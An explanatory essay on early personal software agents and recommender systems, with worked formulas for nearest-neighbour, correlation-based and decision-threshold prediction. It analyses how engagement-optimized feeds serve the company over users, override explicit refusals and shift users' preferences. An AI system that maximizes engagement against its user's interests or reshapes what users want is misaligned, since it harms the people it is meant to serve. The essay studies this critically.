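# Early visions of personal software agents and the misalignment of recommender systems

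## What are personal agents and recommender systems, and when is one misaligned?

A personal agent is software that learns about one person and acts or makes suggestions on her behalf. A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, such as news stories, songs or videos, by predicting how she will respond to them. The two share a history. In the early 1990s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto and a few other places wrote programs to help people who received more email and news than they could read. Some of their techniques went into recommender systems, which now choose much of what people see on TikTok, Facebook and X. Personal agents have since come back as AI assistants, which run on large language models (programs that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it). Meta, the owner of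 Facebook and Instagram, launched an assistant called Muse in August 2026. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*).

### One reader, two systems

A reader in early 1994 who wants news about the nuclear weapons that Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union could use Newt (short for News Tailor). Newt is the subject of Sheth's *A Learning Approach to Personalized Information Filtering* (1994), a master's thesis that the computer scientist Pattie Maes supervised at MIT. During the night Newt searches Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion boards that also carried newswire stories, and in the morning it shows her a ranked list of articles. She clicks "+" for articles she wants more of and "-" for the others. Newt stores what it learns in a file of weighted words. In one of Sheth's sample files,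 "ukraine" has a weight of 0.475 and "missiles" 0.201. She can open the file and change the weights herself.

In 2026 she opens TikTok. Its main feed, For You, is a stream of short videos, and TikTok (2023) says most of its users spend their time there. She doesn't have to rate anything. According to TikTok's advice to users, its software can learn from how long she watches a video, whether she finishes it, her likes, comments and searches, and the accounts she follows.

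Both systems predict how she will respond, but they put the prediction to different uses. Newt favours the articles whose words best match her profile, and the profile changes only when she rates something or edits it. Nobody earns more if she reads for another hour. TikTok has given only broad indications of how its feed chooses videos, but X, the former Twitter, released code for its own feed in January 2026. For each post the software estimates the probability of 15 different actions, as the trade publication PPC Land reported. Eleven of them show attention or approval, such as a like, a reply or time spent on the post, and four show rejection, such as blocking the author. The documentation from X gives a post's final score as a weighted combination of these predictions. In symbols,

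score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

where each p is the probability that she will take a certain action and each w is the weight that X attaches to it. The arithmetic is hardly more complicated than Newt's. But the terms of the sum are now things she might do on X, and X decides how much each of them is worth. X also earns money from the advertisements that appear among the posts.

Her power to correct the system also differs. On TikTok she can press "Not Interested" in the Share menu or after a long press on the video. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this button with software-controlled accounts in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They trained each account on cooking, fitness or sports betting, copied its viewing history onto new accounts, and had the copies behave differently for the next 200 videos. Pressing the button and skipping videos both reduced the number of videos on the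 topic, but the button usually worked better.

Some of the copies then went back to watching the topic. If a copy had only skipped videos before, the feed now showed it significantly more of the topic than it showed a twin that kept skipping. This happened in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for betting. For copies that had used the button, it happened in two runs for cooking, two for fitness and one for betting. Watching again gives the feed new evidence, so the topic's return is not clearly a malfunction. Still, in five of these fifteen runs, later watching outweighed a long series of explicit refusals. Unlike real users, the test accounts never liked, commented or followed, and Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that real users would see the same rates.

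### The basic terms

A user model is a stored description of a person that a system uses to predict what she wants or will do. Newt's user model was the file of weighted words.

A system can build its user model from explicit ratings, which the user gives deliberately, such as 4 out of 5. It can also use implicit signals, which are behaviour that the system treats as a judgement, such as a click or the time spent on an article. According to Middleton's 2001 survey of the field, *Interface agents*, ratings usually make for better learning but require effort from the user, often a lot, while observing the user is the least intrusive method but generally the hardest to learn from.

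Early evidence suggested that software could learn what people like by watching them. GroupLens, a system that predicted how readers would rate Usenet articles from 1 to 5, was tested in a public trial in 1996 with 250 registered users. *GroupLens* (Konstan, Miller and colleagues, 1997) reports that readers who spent a long time on an article were more likely to rate it highly. The system used collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's response to an item from the responses of people with similar past ratings. In a recipe newsgroup, these personal predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the ratings readers went on to give, compared with 0.05 for the average rating of all readers, presumably because vegetarians and meat-eaters want different recipes.

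The developers of Tapestry, a 1992 Xerox system, coined the phrase "collaborative filtering". Resnick and Varian (1997), in *Recommender Systems*, preferred the broader name that stuck. They meant systems that take in people's recommendations, combine them and pass them on to the right recipients. Middleton counted recommender systems as one type of agent, so the two categories were never clearly separate. In *The Baptism of “Recommender Systems”* (4TU.Ethics and Technology, 2026), the philosopher Alexandru Mateescu objects to the name. People associate recommendations with trust and expertise, and Mateescu argues that the word distracts from these systems' influence on what people attend to and prefer. That seems right, though it is hard to know how much the word has mattered.

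Engagement is measured activity on a service, such as clicks, viewing time, comments, shares and return visits. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system maximizes in place of what people want from it. Engagement can be a proxy for how much a reader values a service, and so can a count of "+" clicks. Every system that learns from its user relies on some proxy, because no program can directly measure what the user wants. A principal is the person or organisation whose interests an agent exists to serve. The term comes from law and economics, where a principal appoints an agent to act for her, but the agent may have its own reasons to do something else.

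### Three ways to fail a user

Misalignment is a lasting gap between what a system pursues and what its users want or would endorse on reflection. A program that recommends one dull article has made an error, but it is misaligned if its list is dull in the same way every morning because of what it maximizes. The gap can arise because the program pursues a poor proxy for what users want, because it serves someone else's interests, or because the user changes.

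A recommender system can be misaligned when it uses behaviour as a proxy for what the user wants. A user may watch an angry video about Ukraine to the end and afterwards wish she had not, but the feed records that she finished it and shows her another. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a program that ran on her own computer and that only she controlled could make the same mistake. Middleton wrote that if one assumes monitored behaviour is an example of what the user wants, one can infer a positive example from it. The GroupLens result supports that assumption for people reading newsgroups in 1996, when no system was choosing articles to lengthen their reading times. It is much weaker evidence about a feed that selects videos to increase viewing time.

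A system with an excellent proxy may still serve someone other than its user. The 1995 MIT News article *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* reports that Maes distinguished "task bots", which do general work for everyone on a network, from the "user bot", which knows one user's interests and habits and acts on her behalf. In a *Wired* interview that year, now in a collection of predictions at Elon University, Maes described agents as "always looking to help the user". A company that runs a feed also has its own interests and those of its advertisers. These can be compatible with the user's interests, as when a customer finds a book she likes and both she and the bookshop gain. Jannach, Resnick and colleagues (2016) proposed that research on recommender systems should consider the provider's perspective as well as the consumer's. When their interests conflict, a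 more accurate user model can leave the user worse off, because it helps the company predict what will keep her watching.

The hardest case is preference shift, in which a system changes what its user wants. Sheth expected readers' interests to change and designed Newt to follow them. Newt could even search outside a reader's known interests, partly to match "a presently unknown but real user interest", meaning one the reader already had. Suppose instead that a feed shows a user videos about sports betting for a month, and they leave her wanting to bet. If the feed then shows her more of them, it is giving her what she now wants, and its predictions may well be more accurate than before. Whether it has failed her depends on whether it is judged by what she wanted before that month or after it. The phrase "would endorse on reflection" is meant to address such cases, but it does not settle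 them all, because the videos may also have changed how she reflects. Preference shifts are not always harmful, since people go to teachers and newspapers partly to acquire new interests.

Each of these problems needs a different remedy. Asking a user a day later whether a video was worth her time would improve the proxy, but it would not address a company's competing aims. Giving her sole control of the agent would remove the rival principal without improving the proxy. Neither step would prevent preference shift, because an agent that serves only her and measures her preferences well can still change them.

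### Five assumptions

The five premises below are a reconstruction from what the designers of the 1990s built and from remarks they made along the way. The designers did not list their premises themselves, and another reader of the same papers might divide them differently.

1. What a person does shows what she wants.
2. The agent answers to its user.
3. Her wants exist before the agent does, and the agent does not alter them.
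4. She can see and correct what the agent has learned.
5. A mistaken suggestion costs her little.

The designers did not treat all of these in the same way. Sheth thought builders had a duty to let users correct the agent, so that "complete control over the user profile rests with the user". Newt gave this control to users who were willing to read a list of weighted words.

The assumption that mistakes do little harm was based on an analysis by Konstan and colleagues, who compared several domains by what a person gains from a right prediction and loses from a wrong one. A Usenet reader could dismiss an unwanted article in a few seconds, and a valuable article she missed tended to resurface in later discussion. A bad film wasted $7 and half an hour. For a lawyer, missing an important precedent could be very expensive. They therefore claimed that mistakes did little harm in Usenet news, and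 did not extend the claim to everything a program might recommend. They also assessed each item separately, so their analysis leaves out any cumulative effect of many slightly wrong suggestions. Some agents of the period already did more than make suggestions. For example, Middleton's survey includes Sardine, which negotiated with travel agents to buy its user an airline ticket.

### Timeline, 1987–2026

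| Year | Name |
|---|---|
| 1987 | *Knowledge Navigator*, Apple's concept film |
| 1992 | Tapestry, Xerox |
| 1994 | Newt, MIT; Maes's article "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload" |
| 1995 | HOMR (music) and Webhound (web pages), MIT |
| 1996 | Public trial of GroupLens |
| 1997 | The term "recommender systems" |
| 1998 | Microsoft's purchase of Firefly, a company from Maes's group |
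| 2006 | Facebook's News Feed; the Netflix Prize |
| 2009 | Facebook's "Like" button |
| 2012 | YouTube's switch to watch time |
| 2018 | Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" |
| 2022 | ChatGPT, OpenAI |
| 2026 | X's release of its feed code (January); Muse, Meta (August) |

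## What did the agent visions of the 1980s and 1990s promise?

The computer scientist Alan Kay led the Xerox group that developed overlapping windows for personal computers in the 1970s, and later worked for Apple. In *Alan Kay interviewed for the TV series* (1990), a transcript from the documentary series *The Machine that Changed the World*, he traced the idea of an agent to the late 1950s and John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. In Kay's account, McCarthy expected networks to supply knowledge as utilities supply power. People would then need "an expert in finding things", even if it was less clever than they were, and they would have to give it advice. McCarthy called it the "advice-taker". Kay may have simplified the history somewhat, since McCarthy's 1959 paper on the advice taker is about a program that reasons from facts people tell it, and its main example is a man getting to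 the airport.

In *Computer Software*, a 1984 article in *Scientific American*, Kay had already credited McCarthy with the idea and Oliver Selfridge, McCarthy's colleague at MIT, with the word "agent". As Kay described it, the two men had in mind a "soft robot" that lived inside the computer. The user would give it a goal, and it would work out the necessary operations and ask her for advice when it got stuck. Kay suggested that such an agent might, for example, search around the clock for things its user cared about and present them as a personal magazine. But he was wary, because people would be disappointed if a program seemed intelligent and turned out not to be.

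Over the next ten years other people filled in this outline, in ways that do not fit together very well.

### The professor's assistant

Apple's *Knowledge Navigator* is a film of about five minutes from 1987. A professor comes into his office and opens a tablet computer, which nobody could yet buy. On its screen, Phil, a talking figure in a bow tie, tells him who has called and what is on his calendar. The professor has to give a lecture on deforestation, so he asks for the new articles he hasn't read, and Phil asks whether he wants only journal articles. The professor then calls a colleague by video, and they put together a simulation for the class. Willison (2024), in *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)*, found OpenAI's video introducing its GPT-4o model very similar.

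Phil evidently has a detailed model of the professor, because the professor never has to explain who his friends are or what he has read. But the film does not show how Phil learned this, whether the professor can inspect the model, or what happens when the model is wrong.

The film's origins explain some of these gaps. NeXT, the company Steve Jobs founded after leaving Apple, was courting universities, and many of their computing experts complained that Apple had no vision for its future products. Apple's chief executive, John Sculley, was due to speak in October 1987 at Educom, a conference on computing in higher education. Bud Colligan, who ran Apple's marketing to universities, paid for the film from his budget. In a 2011 account for Dubberly Design Office, Colligan recalled that the team made it in six weeks and that it "had nothing to do with our product strategy". Three months after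 Educom, Apple's head of products was not ready to present the real strategy at the Macworld trade show, so Sculley repeated his talk, including the film, and the press hailed it as Apple's new vision.

Even the talking agent was partly a storytelling device. Hugh Dubberly, the film's creative director, explained in an account from Dubberly Design Office (2007) that without it the professor would have sat in silence, "pointing mysteriously at a screen". So the film is poor evidence of what Apple meant to build, but better evidence that an audience of the time found the idea of an assistant that already knew everything it needed to know attractive. Apple made its money by selling computers, and nothing in the film gives the company a reason to want the professor to spend longer with Phil than he needs to.

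Dubberly (2024), in *Making Knowledge Navigator*, places Kay's ideas at the core of the film, although Kay had no direct part in it. Apple later made several more films of this kind. Early in that work, Kay remarked that the main question was "is this the way we want to use technology?" rather than whether the technology was probable.

### Rules or observation

In *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, the designer Thomas Erickson distinguished two meanings of "agent", software that adapts to its user and software that looks to the user like an animate being. Phil looked like an animate being, but his apparent ability to adapt was scripted. Information Lens, which Thomas Malone and colleagues at MIT described in *Intelligent Information-Sharing Systems* in 1987, was a working program, but it had no face and did not learn.

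Malone studied how organisations coordinate their work, and Information Lens was for people in organisations who received too much email. Senders filled in templates, such as a meeting announcement with separate fields for the time, place and topic. Recipients wrote rules based on these fields. A user could write a rule that moved any request for action from her manager into a folder called "Urgent". Rules could remove unwanted messages and also find wanted ones. If a sender addressed a message to "Anyone", the rules of people who were not on the original list could pick it up.

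Here the user model is the list of rules. None of it comes from watching the user, and she can read and change every line. But the program cannot act on an interest she hasn't written down. It also relies on senders to fill in the templates honestly. Colleagues usually have reason to do so, but a stranger with something to sell may not. Malone and colleagues also considered "economic" filtering, in which prices or costs help determine what gets through.

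Pattie Maes thought it was too much to expect users to write their own rules. Her 1994 article "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload", excerpted by Elon University, starts with two trends: news, mail, entertainment and even social life were moving onto computers, and more and more users had no training. In the interface style called direct manipulation, users have to start every task and monitor every event themselves. Maes concluded that untrained users would need to be able to delegate tasks to use future computers effectively.

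A year later, Maes's *Intelligent Software* compared three ways of building an email agent. In its example, an executive wants his assistant to receive a copy of every message that contains the word "meeting". In the first approach, he writes that rule himself. In the second, engineers give the program general knowledge: people may have assistants, this user has one named George, an assistant should know the boss's schedule, and a message about a meeting may contain scheduling information. The program then deduces that George should get a copy. In the third approach, which Maes favoured, the program watches the executive forward such messages until it detects the pattern, then offers to forward them for him.

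Maes objected that the first kind of agent is only as good as its owner's initiative and programming ability. The second had produced no commercial agents in 40 years, and people might find it hard to trust an agent that somebody else had instructed. An agent that learns from its user avoids these problems. But according to the lecture notes in Brandeis University's *Agents*, which summarize the 1994 article, the work has to involve a lot of repetition, and the repetition has to differ between users. (If everyone did the same thing, a programmer could build it in.) The agent could learn by observing the user, taking feedback, following explicit instructions, and asking other people's agents for advice.

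Mackay, Malone and colleagues (1989) found in *How Do Experienced Information Lens Users Use Rules?* that people without much computer experience could write and use rules effectively. But the people they studied had kept using Information Lens, so the finding doesn't show how many others would have written rules.

The forwarding example also makes learning look easier than it often is. The executive forwards messages deliberately, and the agent offers to do the same thing, so it doesn't need to know why the executive does it. An agent that selects news has to infer from one article someone read that she wants to read a different one. Maes saw that even a reliable pattern may not be worth repeating. She listed as unanswered the questions of whether an agent should copy its owner's bad habits or correct them, and who would decide what counted as an improvement.

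Her premise about overload has held up better than her premise that untrained people would have to delegate in order to use computers. Touch screens made direct manipulation simple enough for small children, but there is now far more news, mail and video than anyone could sort by hand.

### A reader who pays for ten pages

Nicholas Negroponte co-founded the MIT Media Lab, where Maes worked. In *Being Digital* (1995), parts of which are in the Elon University collection, he compares the ideal interface to "a well-trained English butler". The butler answers the phone, recognizes the callers, judges when to disturb its employer and may tell a white lie on his behalf. In another chapter, *Digital Fables and Foibles*, Negroponte imagines a house in which the phone never rings. If the butler decides to put a call through, the nearest doorknob may say, "Excuse me, madam." The agent needs to know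 about some field and the user's relation to it, including her tastes and acquaintances. It would learn these things over time, as a friend or a human assistant does. Weiser had already criticized the human model in *Ubiquitous Computing and Interface Agents* (1992), calling it "an appealing panacea, and so dangerous".

Negroponte thought an agent should mainly reduce the amount of information that reached its user. In *Less Is More*, a 1994 column for *Wired*, he wrote that people want "fewer bits, not more". An agent would read every newspaper, catch every broadcast and make a personal summary. The Media Lab had been building prototypes for years. *The Electronic Broadsheet*, from 1991, describes a project called Newspace, in which software analysed incoming news and passed it to a user model, which selected a subset to display.

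Negroponte called the finished product The Daily Me. It would mix the headlines with stories about the reader's acquaintances, people she would see the next day and places she was about to visit. He suggested that she might pay the *Boston Globe* a lot more for ten pages than for a hundred, if she were confident they were the right ten. When the reader pays for the selection, the newspaper earns more by leaving things out, and both of them benefit from an accurate user model, whereas a newspaper that sells advertisements on every page has a reason to prefer the longer edition.

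He gave no evidence that readers would pay in this way. According to PopMatters' *Been Digital*, his most notable error concerned the economics of the media. He expected customers to pay extra for personalization and advertising-funded media to decline, but search and advertising became the largest online business.

Negroponte thought a reader might prefer The Daily Us to The Daily Me on a Sunday afternoon, with a crossword, a good laugh, bargains in the advertisements and articles about "things we never knew we were interested in". That phrase suggests that the interests already existed, as Sheth assumed about Newt's readers, though a good article can also create a new one. In the passage that Elon University reprints, Negroponte proposes a knob, like a volume control, for turning personalization up or down. Another control would move political stories from left to right. The knob is hard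 to reconcile with the butler because it is direct manipulation. The reader sets the filter herself and can change it to suit her mood. She could also use it to shut out every view she dislikes, but she would know that she had done so.

The filtering software could run at the newspaper or in the reader's home. *The New York Times* might prepare a separate edition for each reader, or it might broadcast perhaps five thousand stories to everyone and let a machine in the reader's home choose among them. Negroponte expected both, as another excerpt at Elon University shows, and he presented them mainly as technical arrangements. But the choice also affects who holds the user model, because the newspaper needs it to prepare individual editions, while a reader whose own machine selects the stories can keep it private.

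### Whether to trust the servant

Negroponte recognized this difference when he wrote about privacy. In the *Wired* column he observed that people are comfortable with an all-knowing agent in their television, pocket or car, but "rightly less sanguine" about one in the wider network. In a passage preserved by Elon University, he pointed out that butlers and maids have testified against their former employers often enough. An agent's detailed knowledge of its user makes it useful, but disclosing that knowledge could do the user great harm. In an extract at Elon University, he predicts a collection of programs and appliances, each good at one thing and "very good at communicating with the others", rather than a single Orwellian agent. That would remove the central watcher, but the agents could still spread personal information.

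Kay was more concerned with whether an agent would do what its user wanted. His essay *User Interface* (1989), published in a 1990 book on interface design, describes agents as "guide", "coach" and "amanuensis" (a secretary who takes dictation). Parry's *Manipulation versus management, tools versus agents* summarizes the essay's argument that people have always extended their powers in two ways, by handling tools and by persuading others to work towards their goals. The user of a tool asks how efficiently she can handle it, while the user of an agent cares first about how far she can trust it and second about its power. Kay therefore required an agent to explain itself well enough to give its user confidence that it was working for her and was not an "escaped genie". He predicted that agents would spread quickly where mistakes matter little and are easy to undo, and slowly elsewhere. Konstan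 and colleagues later made a similar distinction when they compared Usenet articles with legal precedents.

Maes expected trust to grow with experience. "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time", she told *Wired* in an interview excerpted by Elon University. The sociologist Sherry Turkle reported in 1995, in a passage also at Elon University, that Maes compared building this trust to getting used to a new human assistant and thought it went fastest when agents could explain their decisions. Maes and Kay therefore agreed on the value of explanation.

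But trust that comes from experience is relevant to a narrower question than Kay's. A month of correctly sorted mail is good evidence that an agent can sort mail, but very weak evidence about who else can read its file on its user or what it would do if its maker's interests conflicted with the user's. Maes raised some of these matters in *Intelligent Software*, where she asked how to keep the agent's personal information private and whether users should be responsible for what their agents do. Rogers, in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, quotes a 1995 interview in which she worried about agents "purchasing something you don't want on your behalf". She was nevertheless convinced that people would not be able to live without them.

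Kay and Maes disagreed more about what people should have to learn. Kay took the idea that "learning to use tools reshapes us" from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. On this view, the printing press mattered because it changed how readers thought, and the computer would do the same. Kay hoped that the change would be for the better, but he believed that people had to be able to write in the new medium as well as read it, by making their own tools. He had been struck by seeing children program in LOGO, a language for beginners. When he was designing a desktop computer in the late 1960s, he already believed that people had to be able to program a machine for it to be truly theirs. Maes wanted to give almost anyone the kind of support staff that only "a few privileged people" had, without asking them to program. If Kay was right about tools, such a staff would also change the people who relied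 on it.

### How the visions treat the five assumptions

The table compares the visions on the five assumptions. Several entries are judgement calls, particularly those for the film, which tells a story instead of making an argument.

| Vision | 1. Behaviour shows wants | 2. Agent answers to user | 3. Wants exist beforehand and stay unaltered | 4. User can see and correct | 5. Mistakes cost little |
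|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kay | User states her goals, in the older idea he reports | Questioned | Questioned | Required, through explanation | Only where undoing is easy |
| Information Lens | Not needed | Implied | Implied | Built in | Not discussed |
| *Knowledge Navigator* | Not discussed | Implied | Implied | Implied for requests only | Not discussed |
| Negroponte | Implied | Questioned for agents in the network | Mostly implied | Stated, with the knob | Not discussed |
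| Maes | Stated, with doubts about bad habits | Stated | Questioned | Stated, through feedback and instructions | Questioned for purchases |

The second assumption was natural for people who pictured the user as an employer, since an employer can dismiss a servant who works for someone else. The comparison fits less well when a company runs the agent and keeps what it has learned. By 1995 Maes was a founder of one such company, Agents, Inc., but *Intelligent Software* does not mention how the company would make money.

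## How did the first agents learn what their users wanted?

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes two prototypes from Pattie Maes's group at MIT, one for email and one for scheduling meetings, that learned by imitating their users. Each agent recorded what its user did. When something new arrived, it searched the record for similar situations and predicted that the user would do the same again. Neither agent had a theory of what its user was trying to achieve.

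### Copying the user

When a message arrives, the mail agent describes it by a fixed list of features that Maes and Kozierok chose by hand, such as the sender, the recipients, the words in the subject line and whether the user has replied. The agent then computes the distance between the new message and each one in its memory, which is smaller the more alike the two messages are. Features that have predicted the user's actions well count for more. If she nearly always files mail from a certain sender in a certain folder, then sharing that sender makes the distance between two messages much smaller.

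Each of the closest remembered messages, say five of them, counts as a vote for whatever the user did with it, weighted by 1/d, where d is its distance from the new message. Suppose she filed four of the five in a folder called "Projects", at distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and deleted the fifth, at a distance of 0.8. Filing gets 5 + 2.5 + 2 + 2 = 11.5 and deleting gets 1.25, so the agent predicts that she will file the new message too.

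The agent also computes how confident it should be:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × m/N

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest message with the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of close messages with that action. The terms d₂ and n₂ are the same quantities for all other actions. N is the number of messages consulted, and m is the number of those within a maximum distance. If all five messages in the example are within that distance, the confidence is (1 − 0.05/0.8) × 5/5, or about 0.94. The factor m/N keeps the confidence low while the agent has seen few messages like the new one.

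Above a "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action. Above a higher "do-it" threshold, it performs the action without asking, and the user can call up a report of everything it did this way. The user sets both thresholds separately for each action, so she might let the agent file messages at 0.9 but delete them only at 0.99 or above.

Confidence tends to be higher when the agent is right, but the 0.94 is not a probability. The formula does not ensure that the agent will be right 94 times in 100. Maes and Kozierok suggested showing the user a chart of the agent's past predictions, right and wrong, with the confidence of each, so that she could see where to set the thresholds.

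She can also correct the agent. If she ignores a suggestion and does something else, the agent stores what she did as a new example. When the calendar agent gets a meeting wrong, it asks whether it has misrated how important a particular colleague or topic is to her. She can train the mail agent deliberately by making up a message with only the sender filled in and dragging it to the right folder. Once the memory is full, the agent deletes its oldest examples, which gradually clears out examples of habits she has dropped.

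Because the agent keeps individual examples instead of reducing them to rules, it can justify a suggestion by pointing to earlier messages and what the user did with them. This partly provides the explanations Alan Kay wanted from agents. It shows the user which of her actions the agent is copying, but not whether her reason for them still applies. If she deleted a colleague's messages for a week because she was on holiday, and no feature records the holiday, the agent stores the deletions without the reason for them.

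The early evidence that this worked came mostly from simulations. The group ran seven calendar agents through several months' worth of invented meeting problems. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all the wrong ones. The group had only just begun tests with real people in its own office. Maes and Kozierok expected the agents to take longer to learn from real users, who would be less consistent.

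For Newt, the news agent from the same group, Sheth gives the rule by which a click on "+" or "-" changes the file of weighted words:

new weight = old weight + (learning rate × feedback × weight of the word in the article)

The feedback is positive for "+" and negative for "-", and the learning rate sets how strongly one click counts. So if the reader clicks "-" on a badly written article about Ukraine's missiles, the weights of both "ukraine" and "missiles" fall, even though she is still just as interested in them. Sheth noted the assumption that a click refers to everything in the article. With extra effort, a reader could avoid this by giving feedback on only the author or one passage.

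Each Newt agent was a population of such profiles. Feedback raised or lowered a profile's "fitness", and Newt dropped the weakest profiles. It made new ones by swapping parts between two profiles, or by replacing a newsgroup in one profile with a similar newsgroup. Newt used this genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, to explore beyond a reader's known interests. Maes wrote that in a system of this kind, each generation matched its owner's interests better than the last.

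The results with real readers were less consistent. Nine volunteers tried Newt for two weeks, and Sheth charted the feedback of the six who used it for more than half the expected time. Newt's performance was consistent and improving for three of them and, to a lesser extent, for a fourth, but showed no pattern for the other two. The software crashed and lost data, and the volunteers could choose whether to use the genetic algorithm, so the trial did not test the algorithm well. Other difficulties came from the volunteers themselves. Some read interesting articles but forgot to click "+", and others tried different kinds of feedback before settling on what they wanted. Those who already understood text processing quickly got a lot out of Newt, while some of the rest found its choices inexplicable.

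### Borrowing other people's opinions

An agent that copies one person starts with an empty memory and has little information to use when that person encounters something unlike anything in its record. For music and books, Maes's group had the agents exchange recommendations. According to lecture notes from Brandeis University, each agent recorded its user's likes and dislikes, looked for agents whose users had similar tastes, and accepted recommendations from them.

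The music service was Ringo, the forerunner of the company Firefly. Its users rated musicians from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. In *Social Information Filtering*, Shardanand and Maes (1995) compared four algorithms that turned these ratings into recommendations without using any information about how the music sounded. One relied on people whose ratings had a small average squared difference from the user's. Another used the ordinary correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two people's ratings rise and fall together. A third modified the correlation by measuring each rating from the neutral point of 4 instead of from the person's own average, and ignored people whose correlation with the user was too low. The fourth compared musicians instead of listeners, and predicted a user's rating of one musician from her ratings of others who appealed to the same people.

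Shardanand and Maes found that the modified correlation did best overall, considering both its accuracy and how many predictions it could make. To see why the correlation was modified, suppose one listener rates three bands 5, 6 and 7, and another rates the same bands 1, 2 and 3. The ordinary correlation between their ratings is 1, even though the first listener likes all three bands and the second likes none. When the ratings are measured from 4, the correlation is −0.71.

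GroupLens used ordinary correlations, which ignore whether a person's scores are high or low overall, and its designers regarded this as an advantage. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens: An Open Architecture for Collaborative Filtering of Netnews*, pointed out that people use a rating scale differently. If one reader only gives scores from 3 to 5 and another only from 1 to 3, but they rank articles in the same way, then a 5 from the first becomes a prediction of 3 for the second. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether a person who gives low ones is a harsh marker or dislikes everything. Ringo partly avoided this problem by telling users what each number meant.

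The calculation is short enough to do by hand. Ann, Ben and Cal have all rated four articles from 1 to 5. Ben and Cal have also read a new one, and the system has to predict how Ann would rate it.

| Article | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| New | ? | 5 | 2 |

Each person's average over the four shared articles is 3. Subtracting it leaves 2, −2, 1, −1 for Ann; 1, −1, 2, −2 for Ben; and −2, 2, −1, 1 for Cal. Multiplying Ann's and Ben's numbers article by article and adding the products gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. Their correlation is this total divided by the largest total that numbers of this size could produce, which is the square root of the product of their two sums of squares. Both sums of squares are 10, so the largest possible total is also 10, and the correlation is 8/10 = 0.8. For Ann and Cal, the products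 add up to −10, so the correlation is −1.

The prediction starts from Ann's average and adds everyone else's deviation from their own average, weighted by their correlation with Ann:

prediction = 3 + (0.8 × (5 − 3) + (−1) × (2 − 3)) / (0.8 + 1) = 3 + 2.6/1.8 ≈ 4.4

The divisor is the sum of the correlations' absolute values. Cal's low rating raises the prediction because Cal has so far disliked whatever Ann liked. Without Cal, whom Ringo's preferred method would have ignored, the formula gives 5. It would still give 5 if Ben's correlation with Ann were only 0.1, because with only one other reader the weight appears in both the numerator and the divisor and cancels out.

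Four articles are also very little evidence. If Ben had assigned his four scores to the articles at random, he would have agreed with Ann at least this well one time in six. Konstan and colleagues therefore gave less weight to correlations based on few common ratings.

The method assumes that people who agreed in the past will agree again, which was not obvious in 1994. Resnick and colleagues cited an earlier study that had found very small correlations among five people's preferences for newswire articles. They suggested that a larger group might contain better-matched pairs, and that two people might agree about technical articles but not about jokes. GroupLens therefore kept separate ratings for each newsgroup. When Konstan and colleagues later pooled the newsgroups, the predictions got worse.

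The public trial of GroupLens began on 8 February 1996 and lasted seven weeks. Miller, Riedl and Konstan (1997), in *Experience with GroupLens*, described Usenet as a source whose value was falling because so much of what people posted there was poor, and they hoped that shared ratings would restore it. The 250 registered users were volunteers who had downloaded a modified news reader. They submitted 47,569 ratings, about 190 each, and received more than 600,000 predictions for 22,862 articles. Konstan and colleagues found that personalized predictions beat the average rating for jokes and Linux development as well as for recipes. These are the correlations with the ratings that readers actually gave:

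| Newsgroup | Average of all readers | Personalized prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Recipes | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Linux system development | 0.41 | 0.55 |

Personalization helped most where people's tastes differed most. The predictions were still rough, since a correlation of 0.62 accounts for about 38% of the variation in ratings, and 0.33 for only 11%. Seeing a prediction may have influenced people's ratings, so Konstan and colleagues repeated the analysis for users who had not seen one before rating, and got the same results.

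Predictions of this quality were useful partly because GroupLens let readers decide what to read. It showed each prediction as a row of stars or a bar beside the headline, and usually kept articles with low predictions on the list. Konstan and colleagues thought it very important to give "advice rather than exercise censorship".

### When is a guess good enough to act on?

An agent that files mail or opens a calendar acts on a guess, and some of its guesses will be wrong. Maes accepted this, saying in a 1995 interview, the source of Elon University's *We never will get 100 percent accuracy*, that anyone who delegates a task to a person or a program gives up some accuracy, and that people delegate because they lack the time to do everything themselves. It is therefore important to know how sure an agent should be before it acts. In the mail agent, the user chose this threshold by looking at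 a chart, while Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out where the threshold should be.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) uses a program called Lookout as its example. Lookout reads each email its user opens and estimates the probability that she will want to look at her calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz's team trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If Lookout acts, it opens the calendar and fills in an appointment as best it can.

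There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants this help or doesn't, and Lookout either acts or waits. Each outcome has a utility for her, a number from 0 to 1 that says how good it is. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

acting: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

waiting: p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

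Call B the benefit of acting when she wants help, which is u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). Call C the cost of acting when she doesn't, which is u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Subtracting the second line from the first shows that acting is better by pB − (1 − p)C. This is positive when p is greater than

p* = C / (B + C)

So the agent should act only when p is above p*. If the harm from an unwanted calendar is three times the benefit of a wanted one, say C = 0.6 and B = 0.2, the agent should be at least 75% sure. If the harm and benefit are equal, 50% is enough.

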